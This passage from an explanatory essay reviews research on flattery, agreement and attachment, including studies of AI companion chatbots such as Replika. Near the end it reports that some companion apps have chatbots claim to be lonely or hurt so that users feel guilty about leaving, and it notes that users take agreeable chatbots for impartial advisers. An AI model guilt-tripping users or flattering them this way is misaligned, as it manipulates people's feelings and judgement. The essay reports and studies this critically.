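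Flatterers may not notice what they are doing either. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk recalls Edward Jones's idea that flatterer and target are in a kind of conspiracy without fully knowing it. The flatterer gets goodwill and the target gets to feel admired, so neither has much reason to examine the conversation closely. Ruth's colleague may simply think that the two of them get on well.

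### The department store leaflet

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied how people respond to flattery when its motive is obvious. At HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, they showed participants a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their sense of fashion (HKUST, 2010). The leaflet's writer could not have known how its readers dressed, and participants overwhelmingly recognised the compliments as an attempt to sell them clothes.

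The participants then rated the leaflet and the store, some with only five seconds per question and others with no time limit. Those in a hurry gave far more positive ratings. Chan and Sengupta inferred that people first react warmly to the compliment, then discount it when they have time to consider the motive.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. In a further study, participants learned about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinions of the store fell, but their hurried opinions stayed positive.

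Chan and Sengupta explained these results by distinguishing two attitudes. The explicit attitude is a considered judgement, made after allowing for the motive behind the praise. The implicit attitude is the automatic first reaction, which they thought lay outside awareness. In their account, the first reaction persists alongside the considered judgement and has more influence on later behaviour. According to Scientific American, implicit attitudes also predicted people's stated likelihood of shopping at the store better than explicit attitudes did.

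They also tested why the first reaction was favourable. Before seeing the leaflet, some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others about one they wanted to change. The flattery had less effect on the hurried ratings of people who had affirmed themselves and more effect on those of people who had criticised themselves. This supports Vonk's explanation, because people who already feel good about themselves have less use for a compliment. It also supports Jones's older suggestion that flattery works best on people who doubt themselves.

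The coupon result needs some caution. Medical Economics gives the number of students as 55. If that many took part in the coupon experiment and half of them chose on each occasion, the margin of error would run from about 2 percentage points to about 50. The effect of the delay also has a simpler explanation than a second, hidden attitude. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive as people forget where it came from. After three days, participants may have remembered that they liked the store and forgotten that the leaflet had flattered them.

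Later research on implicit attitudes has made the hidden attitude less plausible. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine methods for reducing implicit racial preferences. All nine worked immediately, but none had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. In 2019, Patrick Forscher, Lai and colleagues pooled nearly 500 studies and found no sign that changing people's implicit scores changed their behaviour. Most of this research used reaction-time tests, and much of it concerned social groups, so it does not refute a finding about hurried opinions of a shop. But it gives little reason to expect that one leaflet would create an automatic attitude strong enough to steer a choice three days later. There is better evidence for the more limited claim that people can enjoy a compliment before they discount it.

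### What onlookers make of it

A flatterer can win over a manager but alienate everyone else in the office, because onlookers are quick to suspect someone who is nice to the boss. In 1998 Vonk called this reaction the "slime effect". Participants formed very negative impressions of people described as pleasant to their superiors and unpleasant to their subordinates. Pleasantness towards a superior aroused suspicion because the superior has something to give.

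The manager can lose as well. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) report seven main studies and six supplementary ones on what people think of leaders who do favours for flatterers. They first asked 105 professionals in Singapore whether they had seen anyone flatter their supervisor, and 69% said they had. Of those, 39% had seen the flatterer get a favour in return, often a pay rise or help with a promotion.

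In one experiment, 181 academics imagined a doctoral student flattering a senior professor at a conference and then asking for help getting a job. Some read that the professor agreed, and the rest read that the professor refused. Those who read that the professor agreed rated the professor as more naive (2.44 against 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 7) and academia as a whole as less fair (3.17 against 3.89).

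In the next experiment, participants prepared a short presentation, believing that they were competing with another person for $10. They then saw messages in which their rival told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. Participants were less willing to sign up for another study with that experimenter if the experimenter had given the rival tips (4.98 against 5.83 out of 7).

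These leaders' naivety ratings stayed well below the middle of the scale, so they didn't look like fools. The academics also thought the professor who agreed was much warmer than the one who refused (*d* = 1.47). But that benefit seems to depend on the observer not knowing the leader. When 124 business students described their own supervisors, those who rewarded flattery seemed less competent than the others and no warmer.

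People think less of such leaders because they seem naive, as a comparison with nepotism shows. Rogers and colleagues asked 802 employees to imagine their own leader agreeing or refusing to recommend someone for a promotion. If the person had flattered the leader first, agreeing made the leader look considerably more naive than refusing did (*d* = 0.95). If the person was the leader's nephew, agreeing made no clear difference to how naive the leader seemed, although it made the leader seem less competent in both cases. People assume that a leader who helps a nephew knows it is favouritism. All of these experiments compared granting a favour with refusing it, so they don't show that merely enjoying a compliment makes a leader look worse.

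People sometimes respond well to flattery aimed at someone else. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae* (Latin for winning an audience's goodwill), had Italian students read a speech by an imaginary political candidate. In their second experiment, the candidate spoke to either university students or farmers, and praised the audience in only some versions. Praise improved the participants' opinion of him even when he was praising the farmers. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that someone who speaks well of others seems kind. Their candidate also praised a whole group in public, which looks less like an attempt to get something from one powerful person.

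In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta found that people who see someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment may approve of the flatterer when they think it over, but their spontaneous reaction is less friendly because they compare themselves with the recipient. Second thoughts can therefore make an envious onlooker more favourable to the flatterer, whereas they made the readers of the leaflet less favourable.

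### People who think badly of themselves

William Swann's self-verification theory predicts that some people will not welcome praise, even though it would help them think well of themselves. Swann argues that people rely on a stable view of themselves to make sense of the world and predict how others will treat them, so they want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. Being called clever gives both praise and confirmation to someone who thinks she is clever, but someone who thinks she is stupid has to choose between them. Researchers can therefore learn most from people with poor opinions of themselves.

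In experiments from the early 1990s, Swann and colleagues let students choose between meeting someone who had evaluated them favourably and someone who had evaluated them unfavourably. Students with negative views of themselves tended to choose the unfavourable evaluator. In a study of married couples, people with negative self-views were more committed to spouses who thought poorly of them than to those who thought well of them.

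Another of these experiments, published in 1990, resembles the one with the leaflet. Students with negative self-views preferred a favourable evaluator when they had to choose in a hurry, but an unfavourable one when they had more time. Swann and colleagues reasoned that people need almost no effort to recognise praise as pleasant, but take longer to compare it with their view of themselves.

In a 2010 meta-analysis of studies of people with negative self-views, Tracy Kwang and Swann compared the wish for praise with the wish for confirmation. The wish for praise had more influence on how people felt, since they were happier after a favourable evaluation. The wish for confirmation had more influence on what they thought, including whether they believed the evaluation, and on the quality of their relationships. The risk of rejection also mattered, as people seemed more willing to accept an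 unflattering opinion from a husband or wife than from someone who might easily leave them. Since Swann devised one of the two theories, a comparison by researchers with no stake in either would be valuable.

This can be reconciled with the finding that self-criticism made people more receptive to the leaflet. Someone who has just written about a trait she would like to change probably still thinks fairly well of herself, and a compliment reassures her. But someone who has been convinced for years that she is unlovable may enjoy the same compliment for a moment and then conclude that the other person doesn't know her.

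### Approval as a reward

Praise can also affect what people do next, as food or money can. Neuroscientists have found that praise increases activity in some of the same brain areas as money, including the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, tested whether this response depends on the praise being deserved. They scanned the brains of 34 students who were searching for a letter T among Ls. After each attempt, one of three coloured cartoon faces appeared. The sincere face displayed "Excellent! Nice" after a fast correct answer but "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The flattering face displayed "Excellent! Nice" after both, and the third face displayed a row of Xs.

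The right nucleus accumbens was more active during sincere praise than during flattery, even though the sincere face was sometimes critical. The students knew from practice which face was sincere, so the result may reflect a preference for honest feedback. It may also reflect predictability, because the students could guess what the flattering face would display more easily than what the sincere face would.

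Surprise is central to reinforcement learning, a theory of how people and other animals adjust their behaviour to rewards. A learner expects a certain reward, compares it with what actually arrives, and corrects the expectation by part of the difference:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

Björn Lindström and colleagues applied the theory to social media in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021). They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and other sites, treating each "like" as a reward. Their question was how long people wait before they post again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but someone who waits misses the likes that another post would have brought. In simplified form, the cost of waiting *t* days is:

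cost = *C* / *t* + *R* × *t*

*C* measures how tiring it is to rush, and *R* is the average number of likes a person has come to expect per day. The best number of days to wait between posts is *t* = √(*C* / *R*). If *C* is 16, for example, a person who expects one like a day should post every four days, and a person who expects four should post every two. People learn *R* from experience, so they should post more often when likes become more plentiful and less often when likes become scarce.

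The timing of real posts fitted this model better than one without learning. That alone doesn't show that likes cause people to post, because someone on an exciting holiday may post more often and also get more likes. So the team ran an experiment in which 176 people posted on an imitation social media site, and controlled how many likes they got. People posted more often when they were getting more likes.

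Other researchers have found that likes can affect what people post as well as when they post. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users whose angry moral posts had attracted more likes and shares than usual later expressed more outrage. In 2024, Ana da Silva Pinho, Lindström and colleagues applied a similar model to Instagram and found that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults.

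The model does not establish whether people learn to find likes rewarding or evolved to respond to any sign of approval, as sociometer theory would suggest. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2023 that likes encouraged occasional posters to post again but made little difference to people who posted out of habit. Approval may help build such a habit, which can then continue with very little approval.

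## Why do people like those who agree with them?

In Randall Gordon's averages, agreeing with people was almost as effective as flattering them, even though someone who agrees doesn't have to say anything kind. Ruth's colleague might have won her over just by taking her side about the piano, without mentioning her patience.

### The bogus stranger

Much of the evidence comes from a method that the psychologist Donn Byrne introduced in 1961. Participants first give their opinions on a list of issues. Later, each reads a questionnaire supposedly filled in by a stranger and rates the stranger. The experimenter has actually filled it in to match the participant's opinions on a chosen share of the issues.

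In *The Similarity and Liking Effects on Interpersonal Attraction*, Singh, Goh and colleagues (2015) asked students for their views on 12 issues, including interracial dating and the ranking of schools, on a six-point scale from "very much in favour" to "very much against". The researchers made the stranger agree by putting the stranger's answer one point from the student's on the same side of the issue, and disagree by putting it three points away on the other side.

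In 1965, Byrne and Don Nelson varied the number of shared opinions separately from the proportion. Only the proportion mattered, so participants liked a stranger who agreed on 4 issues out of 8 about as much as one who agreed on 8 out of 16. When Byrne and Nelson plotted liking against the proportion, the points lay close to a straight line. The Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne* gives the equation, which Byrne called the law of attraction:

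attraction = 5.44 × proportion of shared opinions + 6.62

Attraction is the sum of two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how much the participant likes the stranger and one for how much they would enjoy working together. It can therefore range from 2 to 14, with a midpoint of 8. The law predicts:

at 50% agreement: 5.44 × 0.5 + 6.62 = 9.34

at 100% agreement: 5.44 × 1 + 6.62 = 12.06

By the same equation, a stranger reaches the midpoint by agreeing on only about a quarter of the issues, so participants seem to give strangers the benefit of the doubt. *Attitudes and attraction* (Singh and Simons, 2010) reports that disagreement seems to affect liking more than agreement does. This may be partly because people already expect to like a stranger a little, which leaves agreement less room to improve their opinion. The paper also discusses the possibility that people give disagreement more weight.

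Agreement tends to matter more to people who hold their opinion firmly. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* (Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies in which 428 students read about someone with a strong view on a single issue, such as a tax on junk food. The closer the person's view was to the student's own, the more the student liked them (*r* = 0.46, though this varied considerably between studies). The link was about twice as strong among students who held their view firmly, for instance because it reflected their values, as among those who didn't (0.44 against 0.22). Students with firm views were also more willing to befriend the person the more they liked them (0.46), while among the others, liking had no clear connection with wanting to be friends (0.16).

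### Real and apparent agreement

*Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) pooled 460 results from 313 studies of similarity in attitudes and personality. It separated actual similarity, calculated by comparing two people's answers, from perceived similarity, which is how similar a person thinks they are to the other. Actual similarity correlated with liking at 0.47 and perceived similarity at 0.39.

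But actual similarity mattered much less once people had met. *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context* (Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel, 2013) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation between actual similarity and liking of 0.21 in studies with a short meeting and 0.08 in existing relationships, where it was no longer statistically significant. Perceived similarity predicted liking at every stage.

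It makes sense that agreement matters somewhat less once people have met than it does in Byrne's experiment. A participant in the experiment knows almost nothing about the stranger except a list of opinions, while someone who has spent an hour with a person also knows whether they are funny and whether they listen. Existing couples also vary less in how much they agree, because people who disagree about everything seldom get together. The communication researcher Michael Sunnafrank goes further, arguing that shared attitudes don't drive attraction in most types and stages of relationships. That may be too sweeping, since *Why opposites don't attract* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which matching political views tended to benefit couples.

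Tidwell and colleagues compared actual and perceived similarity at speed-dating events, where 187 students each had four-minute dates with 11 or 12 people. Beforehand, the students described their personalities, interests, backgrounds, and attitudes to politics, religion and casual sex. Across 26 comparisons, actual similarity had almost no relation to romantic liking. The average β, a standardised measure that can be read much like *r*, was 0.005. A second analysis, which allowed for some students being more popular or less choosy than others, showed a tiny effect (0.02). But students who felt they had a lot in common with a date liked that person far more (0.75).

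The last figure probably exaggerates the effect of perceived similarity. Students answered both sets of questions right after the date, and one of the questions about liking was whether the two had "a real connection", which is close to asking whether they had a lot in common. Some students may also have decided that they were similar to their dates because they were attracted to them. When the researchers compared each student's self-ratings with that student's ratings of the date, trait by trait, the average effect was only 0.05. They didn't ask students to guess their dates' political opinions, so the study is better evidence about a general feeling of similarity than about perceived agreement on particular issues.

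Byrne's own experiments are better evidence that apparent agreement can be enough to make people like someone. Reviewers count them as studies of actual similarity, but participants liked an invented person because an experimenter had filled in a questionnaire with answers that matched their own. Ruth could likewise warm to her colleague for seeming to agree with her, even if the colleague privately thought that Helen had every right to sell the piano.

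### Four explanations

Byrne explained the effect by treating agreement as a reward. People want their views of the world to be correct, so they enjoy having someone else confirm them, and they come to like the person they associate with that pleasure. On this account, they can come to like someone without drawing any conclusions about that person.

According to a rival account, people treat agreement as information about the other person. Most people consider their own opinions sensible, so someone who shares them seems sensible too. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) compared the two accounts using 240 laboratory studies. The effect of agreement depended on the proportion of shared attitudes, but also on how central the attitudes were and how salient the information was. Montoya and Horton concluded that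 the results largely fitted the information account. The test doesn't rule out Byrne's account, because agreement on something important could also be more rewarding.

People may also expect someone who agrees with them to like them. *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity-Attraction Relationship* (Condon, 1977) found that shared attitudes made participants like a stranger more by suggesting that the stranger would think well of them. In 1966, Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel had students discuss their opinions face to face with another person and then read what that person thought of them. Students preferred people who liked them, and agreement made no clear difference. Byrne objected that the amount of agreement had varied too little. When he widened the range, he found that both agreement and being liked had an effect.

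Singh and colleagues reviewed later experiments and found that being liked consistently had a stronger effect on attraction than agreement did. They also tested 176 students, some of whom saw ratings showing how much a stranger liked them. Agreement increased attraction even when students had seen these ratings, and its effect added to the effect of being liked. This suggests that agreement doesn't work only by making people expect to be liked.

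Montoya and Horton (2014), in *A Two-Dimensional Model for the Study of Interpersonal Attraction*, combine the second and third explanations by proposing that people judge both whether someone is able to help them and whether that person is willing to. Singh and colleagues measured these judgements as respect and trust. In most earlier experiments that measured more than one of these judgements, trust or the expectation of being liked explained more of the effect of agreement than respect did. In Singh and colleagues' own experiment, respect and trust were about equally important. People therefore seem to take agreement as a sign of goodwill at least as much as of good sense, as the alliance hypothesis would also predict.

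Research outside the laboratory gives this some support. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *You Validate Me, You Like Me, You’re Fun, You Expand Me*, surveyed 620 people, mostly students, about a friend or romantic partner. Feeling certain of being liked was the best predictor of attraction (β = 0.27). Feeling validated, having fun together and gaining new perspectives each separately predicted it too. But people who like someone tend to answer all such questions favourably, so the survey doesn't establish whether these feelings and experiences caused the attraction.

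The fourth explanation is shared reality, the sense that a view is confirmed because someone else holds it. Her colleague's agreement changes Ruth's view of the quarrel before it changes her view of him. She suspected that Helen had behaved badly, and after talking to him she feels that she knows it.

In a 2005 study in Germany by Gerald Echterhoff, Tory Higgins and Stephan Groll, students described an ambiguous character to a listener who supposedly either liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, whether the listener was German or Turkish, but their own memories of the character later shifted in the same direction only when the listener was German. Slanting a description apparently changed students' memories only if they regarded the listener as someone whose view could confirm their own.

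If people use agreement to confirm their opinions, it should matter most when they can't check the facts. *Validating Cognitive and Emotional Urges* (Singh, 2024) reports that shared attitudes do increase attraction more when nobody can verify objectively who is right. Ruth can look up what the piano was worth, so agreement about that should matter less to her than agreement about whether Helen should have asked her first.

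On the whole, the evidence favours explanations based on what people infer about someone who agrees with them, above all that the person will like them and treat them well. Shared reality helps to explain why agreement matters more for opinions that people can't check. Pleasure probably contributes too, but it doesn't account for the results alone. Several experiments that Singh and colleagues cite found that good mood explained part of the effect.

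### Why agreement passes for good judgement

It can be reasonable to think better of people who agree with you. Suppose, as an illustration, that Ruth is 90% sure of something. Half of her acquaintances are good judges, who are right 90% of the time, and the other half are guessing. A good judge will agree with her if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A guesser will agree half the time. Therefore:

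chance that someone who agrees is a good judge = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

chance that someone who disagrees is a good judge = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26%

In 2006, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used similar reasoning to explain why readers trust newspapers that report what they already expected. The weak point is Ruth's 90% confidence. If she ought to be only 50% sure, good judges and guessers are equally likely to agree with her, so their agreement doesn't help her tell them apart.

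Agreement can also be a good reason for Ruth to become more confident. If she and her friend are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they decide independently, they will be right 84% of the time when they agree. If her colleague would have agreed with whatever she said, her confidence should stay at 70%. If he thinks for himself half the time and echoes her the other half, it should rise only to 75%. Even an honest listener's agreement is weaker evidence if he has heard only Ruth's version, because he will repeat any mistake in it.

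Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, accept and remember evidence that supports what one already believes, is one of two habits of mind that make people overrate agreement. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study on their own side was better conducted, even though the researchers had varied which method was paired with which conclusion. Ruth may likewise accept her colleague's argument at once because it supports her view, and search her friend's for flaws because it doesn't.

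Naive realism is the belief that one sees things as they really are. In 1996, Ross and Andrew Ward described how people who believe this expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and conclude that anyone who doesn't must be uninformed, irrational or biased. Robert Vallone, Ross and Lepper had found an example in 1985, when they showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

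A naive realist sees someone who agrees with them as a neutral person who has seen the facts, rather than as a supporter. Users often think the same of chatbots that agree with them. Ruth could therefore believe that she had asked for and received an impartial opinion.

This favourable impression can spread to unrelated skills. Joseph Marks, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2019 that people sorting geometric shapes preferred advice from those who shared their politics. Participants had been able to learn how well each adviser sorted shapes, and they earned money for correct answers, but they still overestimated how good the politically like-minded advisers were at this task.

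### When people value disagreement

People sometimes look for disagreement, especially when they need to get something right, even though Byrne's law predicts that liking keeps rising with agreement all the way to 100%. In 2009, William Hart and colleagues combined studies in which people chose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. People generally preferred supporting information (*d* = 0.36), but they preferred challenging information when it would help them achieve a current goal. Someone preparing for a legal dispute, for example, has a good reason to ask a friend what the other side might say.

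Expertise also affects how much people want criticism. Stacey Finkelstein and Ayelet Fishbach found in 2012 that students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in having a teacher who pointed out their mistakes. Beginners may need encouragement to keep going, while advanced students already know they will continue and want to improve.

A dissenter can also earn respect by turning out to be right. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people quickly form opinions of advisers from their track records and give good advisers more weight. But people still give advice less weight than their own opinion, and advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The experiment with the shapes suggests that accuracy may not be enough to overcome a political disagreement. In a quarrel like Ruth's, events may never prove the friend right.

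Disagreement is probably easier to accept from someone whose affection is secure. As Sprecher and colleagues note, a theory by the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron predicts that people sometimes prefer someone different from themselves, particularly when they are certain of being liked, because that person can offer more new perspectives. If the third explanation above is right and people value agreement partly as evidence of being liked, they should also need it less from a friend who has already shown that she likes them.

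Constant agreement can even make people like someone less. In 1970, Harold Sigall found that people who cared about an issue liked a listener they had won over more than one who had agreed from the start, as Edward Jones's account of ingratiation would predict. Edward Jones, Robert Jones and Kenneth Gergen had reported in 1963 that observers thought less of a person who had something to gain and agreed with someone on nearly everything. The person receiving the agreement may be less suspicious than an observer, as with flattery.

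## What does constant availability do to people?

Ruth's friend had to stop listening after twenty minutes, while the chatbot would have kept replying all night. People describe both good friends and chatbots as "always there", but the phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean that someone lives or works nearby and so sees a person often, that they reliably help when the person is in distress, or that they seem to understand and care whenever they answer. These have different effects, and a chatbot may provide one without the others.

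### Nearness and familiarity

In the late 1940s, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back studied friendships in a housing project for married students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Residents had little choice of flat, so they had rarely moved in next to people they already liked. When asked whom they saw most socially, residents named 41% of their next-door neighbours, but only 10% of those four doors away. People whose flats were beside the stairs also had more friends on the floor above.

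Living close gives people more chances to talk, but just seeing something often can be enough to make people like it. Robert Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect. In experiments he published in 1968, students saw invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each, and preferred the ones they had seen more often. When Robert Bornstein combined more than 200 such experiments in 1989, the average effect was *r* = 0.26. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for liking. Another is that people relax around something that has repeatedly done them no harm.

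Both effects have limits. Later analyses found that liking declines after many exposures. In 1976, Ebbe Ebbesen and colleagues found that residents of a Californian housing complex lived close to both the people they liked and the people they disliked, since nearby neighbours are the ones whose loud music can annoy them. Frequent contact gives people the chance to come to like or dislike each other. The chatbot on Ruth's phone is closer to her than any neighbour, but it is much less likely to annoy her.

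### Help in distress

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory from the 1950s onwards to explain why young children become so upset when they lose a parent. In his account, fear, illness or separation switches on a child's attachment system, and the child seeks a protective adult. Once the child feels safe, the system switches off and the child goes back to exploring. A child who trusts an adult to come when needed can therefore wander further away.

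Mary Ainsworth tested this with a procedure called the Strange Situation. A one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother leaves and returns twice. Infants whom Ainsworth called secure go to their mother when she comes back, calm down and start playing again. Others avoid her, or cling to her and stay upset. Ainsworth had watched the families at home and found that the mothers of secure infants had responded more sensitively to them. Later studies confirmed the link but found it modest, with a correlation of about 0.24.

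Many parents worry that a child who always gets an answer will become more demanding, and studies of babies have produced conflicting results. In 1972, Silvia Bell and Ainsworth reported that in 26 families, babies whose mothers responded promptly to crying cried less later in their first year. But in a larger study in 2000, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Frans Hubbard found that babies whose mothers ignored more of their crying early on cried less often in the following weeks. Among adults, Brooke Feeney reported in 2007 that people whose partners readily accepted their need for support functioned more independently, which she called the dependency paradox.

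So attachment theory doesn't predict that a dependable source of comfort will make people helpless. If a chatbot gives Ruth real security, she should become more willing to ring Helen.

### Feeling understood

The psychologist Harry Reis and his colleagues have argued that closeness depends largely on responsiveness. A husband who is home every evening but never looks up from his phone is available without being responsive. Responsiveness may also partly explain why familiarity increases liking. In a 2011 study, Reis's team had pairs of strangers chat online up to eight times. The more often they chatted, the more they liked each other, partly because each came to see the other as more responsive.

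An experiment with chatbots separates responsiveness from availability more clearly. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had 1,381 people talk to one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. One was a caring companion, one was an assistant that gave help without emotion, and one could only do simple arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar. All three ran on the same language model and were equally ready to answer. The researchers measured loneliness and the feeling of being heard on scales up to 100:

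| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Grammar and arithmetic only | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

Constant availability did not reduce loneliness in the last group. Feeling heard also explained more of the companion's advantage than its perceived conversational skill did, although the researchers measured both after the same conversation and did not vary them separately.

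Brief, regular contact can reduce loneliness without a listener who is free all day. De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. Because people's time is limited, making time for someone can also show that they value that person, as in Tooby and Cosmides's account of the Banker's Paradox. In 2022, Emma Templeton and colleagues found that people felt more connected to conversation partners who replied faster, often within a quarter of a second. People find it hard to reply that quickly unless they are listening closely, whereas a chatbot's speed depends mainly on the company's computers.

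### Chatbots as "hyper attachment" targets

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas argues that people form unusually strong attachments to companion chatbots. De Freitas looks for four established markers of attachment.

The first marker, proximity maintenance, is a lasting wish to stay close. In interviews, 14 users of the companion app Replika described talking to it daily, and some kept it open while they worked. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 Replika users, who rated their relationship with the companion as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend. Only a close family member scored higher. But the researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about Replika, and 72% paid for a monthly subscription,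 so they were probably among its keenest users. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, according to De Freitas. ChatGPT is just as available, so availability alone can't explain the closeness.

Separation distress, the second marker, is grief or longing when the attachment figure is gone. An unusual test came in February 2023, when Replika's owner removed erotic roleplay from the app without warning after an order from the Italian data protection authority. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Sadness and anger both increased,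 and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let existing users go back to the old version.

Some of these users were surely angry at losing a feature they had paid for. To separate grief from disappointment, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. The users expected losing a favourite app or car to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika. But they expected to mourn the Replika more (64 out of 100) than any other product. Only a pet scored higher (75). These are predictions, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

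General assistants can have the same effect on some users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested online. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, but the study concluded that people protested mainly because they had not been given a choice.

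The third marker is using the figure as a safe haven, a source of comfort in distress. Besides the loneliness experiments, De Freitas cites a survey in which 12% of 1,060 American teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. In another survey, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Neither survey shows what would have happened without the chatbot, but the benefit reported in the second would matter a great deal even if it were rare.

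The last marker is a secure base, the confidence that lets someone explore and act independently. De Freitas acknowledges that this is the weakest of the four. In a six-week trial, college students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. Some teenagers also practise conversations with companion chatbots. But few studies have compared such benefits with those of other kinds of support, and teenagers who practise a conversation with a chatbot may not later have it with a person.

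De Freitas explains why the attachment is so strong by comparing chatbots with other things people become attached to. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but doesn't answer. A pet responds, is usually at home and doesn't judge, but it can't show much understanding of a quarrel. People can understand and reassure each other, but they are often busy and sometimes critical. A companion chatbot combines the strengths of all three.

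This comparison rests on reasoning, and nobody has measured how much each feature contributes. The evidence only partly supports the prefix "hyper". Devoted users rated their relationship with the chatbot above the one with a close friend, but they felt closer to a family member and expected to mourn a pet more.

### When the chatbot seems to need the user

Ruth's friend listens partly because seeing Ruth upset makes her want to help. Chatbots can make their users want to help them in the same way. According to De Freitas, a companion that claims to be lonely or hurt activates the user's caregiving system as well as her attachment system. A user who wants to leave must then give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need her. Some companion apps use such appeals to delay users who are trying to leave.

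*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot companion even though they knew it was artificial. But the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so we can't tell from the results how common these feelings are.

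De Freitas proposes two tests of the account. First, a chatbot's displays of distress should keep users talking longer when researchers have first made them more attached to it. Second, guilt and responsibility should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers allow for the comfort those users get from the chatbot. He reports no results for either test. A simpler possibility is that users who stay after a sad goodbye are being polite or curious.

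### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Whether a chatbot helps depends on what people would otherwise have done:

effect of the chatbot = change with the chatbot − change without it

Suppose students start with an average loneliness score of 40. Two weeks later, the average is 36 among those who talked to a chatbot, 37 among those who did nothing special and 32 among those who texted another student. A headline could truthfully report that chatbot users became 4 points less lonely, that the chatbot itself accounted for only 1 of those points, or that chatbot users ended up 4 points lonelier than those who texted a student.

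In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people spent 15 minutes on one of several activities. Average loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, both among those who talked to a chatbot and among those who talked to a stranger online. It fell by 3 among those who watched YouTube, which could be due to chance, and rose by 5 among those who sat alone without a phone and did nothing. Because doing nothing made people lonelier, almost any activity would look good by comparison. These four groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

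The researchers then ran a week-long trial. Each day, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after, while 362 others only gave a rating. Loneliness fell by about 6 points per conversation, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. But it fell by only about a point a day across the week, so most of the relief from each conversation had gone by the next day. Over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast in the group without a chatbot.

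In a longer trial, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers, who had designed the chatbot to be an ideal friend.

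De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which could have favoured the human partner. But a fellow student can also introduce someone to other people or save them a seat in a lecture. These are real advantages of human company, and new students may benefit from them more than most. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a willing classmate, though that finding doesn't help someone who has no classmate to text.

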